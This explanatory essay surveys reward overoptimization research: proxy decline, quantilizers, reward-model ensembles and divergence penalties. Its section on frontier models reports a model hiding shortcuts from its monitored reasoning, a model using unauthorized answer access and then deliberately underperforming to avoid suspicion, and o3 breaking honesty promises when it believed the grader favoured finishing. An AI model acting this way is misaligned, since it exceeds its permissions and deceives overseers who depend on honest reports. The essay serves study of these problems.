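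The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of cases, counting even tiny drops. It did not fall in the other four-fifths or so, although every proxy but the perfect one was wrong and some had almost nothing to do with the goal. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated their worlds and rewards, so it can't be applied to language models, but the result does show that decline is common without being universal.

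They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and all possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

Suppose a designer wants a walker in a fenced field to get as far north as possible, but tells the walker to go as far north-east as possible. At first, every step north-east also takes the walker north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. The only way to make more progress north-east is to follow the fence east-south-east, so each further step improves the proxy but takes the walker south, away from the designer's goal.

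Training repeatedly runs into limits on what the agent can do, and each limit changes the direction of training. After each change, the proxy improves less per step, and the new direction is more likely to lead away from the goal. This is less likely the closer the proxy's direction is to the goal's. Without these limits, training on a proxy that points less than 90 degrees away from the goal would improve performance on the goal forever. The limits therefore cause the decline, much like the limited resource in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

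Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping training early. The designer only needs to know that the goal's direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per step falls below sin θ times its gain in open ground. In the field, θ is 45 degrees, so sin θ is about 0.71. Following the fence yields only 0.38 times the gain in open ground, so the walker stops at the fence.

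Stopping there is right if the goal is north. But east is also 45 degrees from north-east, and if the goal were east, the walker should have followed the fence. The rule is meant to be safe for every goal within the angle, including those the designer does not have. In the experiments it prevented decline in every case, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is smaller when the proxy is accurate, because a small θ allows training to run for longer. If the designer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds. Applying the rule to a language model would also require an estimate of how often the model does each of the things it could do, and nobody can calculate that exactly.

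### Evidence from frontier models

Leading AI models have become far more useful, which is evidence against the claim that training against imperfect rewards quickly leads to net harm. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the Google model scored 53 on the testing firm's index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class. The firm attributes the gain to fewer hallucinations and better performance on agentic tasks. The index is itself a proxy, and reward training is only one cause of the improvement. Still, a gain this large suggests that imperfect rewards have at worst made the models less useful than they could have been. Defenders of the strong reading can reply that further optimization would eventually cause net harm, but developers can replace a proxy before that happens.

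The failures researchers find in frontier training are narrower. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

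Judged by the solutions, the result was net harm, because shortcuts were more common at the end of training than at the start. The penalty may not have caused the increase, since ordinary rewards for high scores can also encourage shortcuts. There is stronger evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, because in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. A developer who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Strathern's sentence fits this case well, because the reasoning was a useful measure of shortcuts until training put pressure on it.

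Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately work against the proxy. There are now signs of such behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's safety documentation for its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

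Their own experiment tests whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes the grader will reward. These are usually the same, so the researchers had to separate them. They took two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

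| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Between the two stages, honesty fell in the left-hand column and rose in the right-hand column, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' frequent mentions of honesty made every copy somewhat more honest, so the gap between the columns is more informative than either figure alone. They found a similar upward trend, averaged across 14 evaluations, when the conflict was over harmless matters of coding style, though its strength varied between evaluations.

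A model that follows its grader can be very useful, because it does what the developers want wherever the grader rewards the right thing. For the same reason, ordinary tests may not distinguish it from a model that shares the developers' aims. Developers usually fix a bad proxy by adding training cases where the proxy and the goal favour different behaviour, and rewarding the right behaviour there. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can earn full marks on those cases too, while still following the grader.

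## Can optimization be limited so that an imperfect proxy still helps?

In Marklund and colleagues' model, an imperfect reward is always useful at some limited level of optimization. Mild optimization tries to build systems that pursue a goal only to such a limited degree. An early version was satisficing, in which the system accepts any option that scores above a threshold. But a disastrous option can also score above the threshold, and building a second system that maximizes the score might be a very effective way to pass it.

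In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact rule in the paper *Quantilizers*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A quantilizer ranks these options by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

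### Why a quantilizer limits harm

Let T(x) be the probability of option x under the trusted distribution, and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q under T, so the quantilizer divides each of those probabilities by q to make them add up to 1, and gives every other option a probability of zero. An option on the boundary gets something in between. So for every option,

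Q(x) ≤ T(x) / q

Now let H(x) be the harm that option x does, which can be any quantity that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by H(x) and adding up over all options gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under T) / q

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times the expected harm from sampling the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which options are harmful, and this bound holds even if the most harmful options have the highest proxy scores. It also holds under heavy tails and when errors depend on the goal.

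The language model's own output can serve as the trusted distribution in the example where one response in 10,000 has a quirk that earns it an undeserved score of 20. The table shows the results as q shrinks, first when each quirky response is worth 0 and then when each is worth −100.

| q | Chance of picking a quirk | Average true value, quirks worth 0 | Average true value, quirks worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
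| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.64 | 1.64 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 3.06 | −6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0 | −100 |

With q = 0.1, even a severe flaw barely matters, whereas best-of-100,000 would pick a quirk almost every time and average close to −100. But a quantilizer fails in the same way if q is too small, as the bottom rows show, so the designer needs at least a rough idea of how much harm the trusted distribution does.

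Best-of-n has a matching guarantee. It can choose x only if x turns up among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times T(x), so the expected harm is at most n times that of the trusted distribution. Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer therefore have the same limit, a factor of ten. The quantilizer has a higher average proxy score, 1.75 against 1.54 for best-of-10, and no rule with the same limit can achieve a higher average. Best-of-10 scores lower because it makes only the very highest-scoring responses close to ten times as likely, while a response that beats 90 per cent of the others becomes 3.9 times as likely.

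GreaterWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for an agent acting in the world, because nobody has a list of everything a person might do. But a close approximation is easy to build for a language model, by drawing 1,000 responses and picking one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. The limit is again a factor of ten, and it stays the same if we draw 100,000 and pick from the top 10,000, whereas in best-of-n every extra draw adds pressure. This contradicts premise 3 of the argument for doom, that more capable systems optimize harder, because q sets the pressure no matter how good the search becomes.

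### What the guarantee depends on

The trusted distribution must itself be safe, because ten times a risk is acceptable only if the risk is small. It must also contain good enough options. If a person would find a solution once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of around one in a billion to find it reliably, and a limit of a billion times the ordinary harm is worthless. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than the trusted distribution is enough.

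Taylor noticed a subtler problem when ordinary actions have large unforeseen effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel out on average. If a person's actions do 1,000 units of hidden harm and 1,001 units of hidden good, a 0.1-quantilizer could do up to 10,000 units of harm, with no guarantee of doing any of the good.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If each choice can make an option ten times as likely, a particular sequence of two choices can become 100 times as likely, and a sequence of 100 choices 10^100 times as likely. The total harm is still at most ten times the ordinary amount if the harms of separate choices simply add up, but that limit can fail when the harm comes from the combination of choices. In an example of Taylor's, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1 and, after a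 million entries, runs the result as software. Coin flips would almost never produce dangerous software this way, but a trading program that could make each choice just twice as likely could produce any software.

One reply is to quantilize once, over whole plans, which keeps the factor at ten however many steps the plan has but loses most of the benefit. For 100 independent decisions whose values follow a standard normal distribution, quantilizing raises the total by about 176 when done one decision at a time, but by only about 18 when done over the whole plan.

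A limited system may also do worse than an unlimited one. In the quirk example with flaws worth 0, a cautious developer with q = 0.1 gets 1.75, while a rival using best-of-1,000 gets 2.9. The rival falls behind only after raising n to about 8,000, so until then the caution looks unnecessary. As a partial answer, Taylor suggests applying the limit only in a restricted domain where unusual effects would be dangerous, and letting the system optimize freely elsewhere. But the designer would have to know in advance where the danger lies, and the lack of that knowledge is much of the reason the proxy was imperfect.

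A satisficer might build a maximizer, because that is a good way to pass a threshold. This objection is weaker against a quantilizer, which imitates a distribution in which people rarely build maximizers. The quantilizer can make that choice at most 1/q times as likely as it is in that distribution.

### Asking several reward models

A developer can also try to make the proxy harder to exploit without limiting the search. One way is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answer, and combine their scores with a rule. Assuming the models make different mistakes, this challenges premise 4, that hard enough optimization eventually exploits any imperfection.

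In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five proxies at a time. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, their main proxies 44 million each and their gold model 7 billion. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels, because human raters disagree roughly that often. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

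With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the gold reward did not decline under either the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty. It did decline under the plain average when the labels were noisy. Every ensemble method still ended with a higher gold reward than a typical single proxy, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone only reduced the decline, but adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which reduced its performance considerably.

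*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion using human preference data. Reward models normally start as language models already trained on a huge body of text. Coste and colleagues had trained all five reward models in an ensemble from the same starting network, changing only the order of the data and the initial settings of the final layer. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each network into five reward models for each task.

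On each task, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on familiar answers, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different starting networks each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. This diversity helped in a test on summaries of Reddit posts, in which a larger reward model compared the best-of-n summaries with the original model's. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3 per cent of the comparisons, those chosen by ensembles whose members shared a starting network won 87.3 per cent, and those chosen by ensembles whose members had different starting networks won 90 per cent.

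Every reward model in the ensemble shared some errors. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, about 8 per cent of the answers in the human data were lists, but reinforcement learning against the ensemble raised the share to roughly 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because including fewer details leaves fewer chances for error.

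To see why combining scores can't remove such errors, write the score from member i as

Mᵢ = G + S + Pᵢ

where S is an error that all members share and Pᵢ is private to one of them. The average is G + S plus the average private error, and the lowest score is G + S plus the lowest private error. S is still there in full in both cases. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, since the members agree about S. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are good at signalling doubt about close calls on familiar kinds of answer, but that far from the training data all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization tends to lead there.

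Suppose each of five reward models has a quirk that one response in 10,000 triggers. Taking the lowest of the five scores practically eliminates the problem if the quirks are independent, because only one response in 10^20 triggers all five, but it doesn't help if the models share the same quirk. With independent quirks, a developer using best-of-1,000 would do worse by averaging the scores than by using a single model, because about five responses in 10,000 would trigger at least one quirk and get an average score of about 4, which still beats nearly all honest responses. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, however, the average usually did as well as any other rule and the lowest score did worse, so the errors their reward models didn't share were probably more like ordinary noise than rare, enormous quirks.

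The choice of judge also affects how well ensembles appear to work. Eisenstein and colleagues found more decline under reinforcement learning when the judge was a general-purpose language model not trained on the preference data, instead of their larger reward model. The larger reward model had probably failed to detect errors that it shared with the proxies. Coste and colleagues' gold model may have had the same problem, so their result shows that an ensemble can stop a decline caused by errors specific to individual proxies, but it provides little evidence about shared errors.

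### Penalties for moving away

Developers more often rely on a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, which Gao and colleagues found to act much like stopping training early. This penalty also targets premise 3, but it limits an average over all outputs, while a quantilizer limits each output separately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting the average is not enough when errors are heavy-tailed.

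Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved score above t with probability 1/t³. A language model could answer as before, except that one answer in 100,000 scores over a million. This would raise its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. The rare answers are no better than the rest, so G hardly changes. If these answers became even rarer and higher-scoring, the average score could rise without limit while the KL divergence approached zero.

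Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but in their theorems G ends up no higher than it started, which is wasted effort rather than net harm. By contrast, they prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises G without limit if the goal and the errors are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with a low divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value, as some do. Once the average score is large, a model can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. A reward with a maximum value would rule out the unlimited version of the problem.

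They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random text were ambiguous, but such strings are very unlike what a language model writes. The highest score found in a search for high-scoring text was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. Using that text one time in 100 would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, roughly that of choosing the best of 1.7 million answers. The search therefore found no way to raise this model's average score much with a small KL divergence.

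This is good evidence against the extreme scenario for two small reward models. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, for two reasons. 16,000 samples could easily miss a very rare quirk, and light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues doubt.

### A penalty that notices rare exploits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. It is the average of (w − 1)² under the starting model, where w is an option's new probability divided by its old one. A large increase in the probability of a rare option therefore counts heavily. In the example with the million-point answers, the KL divergence is 0.0003, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

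The difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties matters even when scores are bounded. In the original quirk example, switching entirely to quirky responses has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2, and a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. Suppose the developer subtracts one point of score per unit of divergence. A score of 20 is well above the KL penalty of 9.2, so the best policy under that penalty picks a quirk more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Under the chi-squared penalty, the best policy picks a quirk about 0.1 per cent of the time.

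Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the right penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in G. For a single choice the reasoning is short. Let r be the correlation between M and G under the starting model, and measure both in standard deviations from their starting averages. The proxy then splits into two parts:

M = r·G + √(1 − r²)·Z

Z is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the goal. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), moving away from the starting model can raise the average of Z by at most √χ², the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

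gain in G ≥ (gain in M − √(1 − r²)·√χ²) / r

If the right-hand side is positive, G has improved, whatever the errors look like. For the 0.1-quantilizer in the quirk example, with quirks worth 0, χ² is 9 and the formula guarantees a gain of about 1.2. The actual gain is 1.75. At q = 0.001 the formula guarantees no gain, although G is still well above its starting point. Any policy that keeps the right-hand side positive is a counterexample to premise 4, because optimization has raised an imperfect proxy and G is certain to have risen too.

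When a system acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can lead to very different outcomes. A car that steers slightly differently from a human driver may end up off the road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to each policy's occupancy measure, the same frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues used as coordinates. They estimate the divergence with an additional network.

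Experiments tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training. In the traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten commutes and the proxy was average speed, which is a sensible guide when cars drive as people do. In all four cases, optimizing the proxy with no penalty left the true reward below that of the starting policy, even though the proxies looked reasonable. Several of the cases came from a collection of known reward-hacking problems, so they provide little evidence of how common such harm is. With a penalty on the occupancy measure, the true reward rose above its starting level, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive than the KL version to the exact strength of the penalty.

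The developer must still choose that strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives it as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the starting policy. That is 0.2σ for a correlation r of 0.98 and 0.87σ for a correlation of 0.5. Estimating r requires some direct judgments of G, and a sample that misses a rare, very harmful flaw will make the estimate too high. Like the quantilizer, the method also depends on its starting point, since it severely penalizes any policy that does things the starting model almost never does.

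Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same divergence to choosing among n answers. Their rule is pessimistic, meaning that it gives less credit to a high score where the reward model is less reliable. They prove that ordinary best-of-n can get worse as n grows, while their rule does not. As in a quantilizer, a separate setting fixes the optimization pressure, and drawing more answers only helps the system follow the rule more exactly. The developer has to match that setting to the reward model's average error on the starting model's answers.

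None of these limits adds information about what people want. Aouad and colleagues call a fixed limit on divergence the consensus recipe against overoptimization. They tested best-of-n and an idealized form of KL-penalized training. As the number of human-style comparisons increased, the highest gold reward grew at the same very slow rate for both methods.
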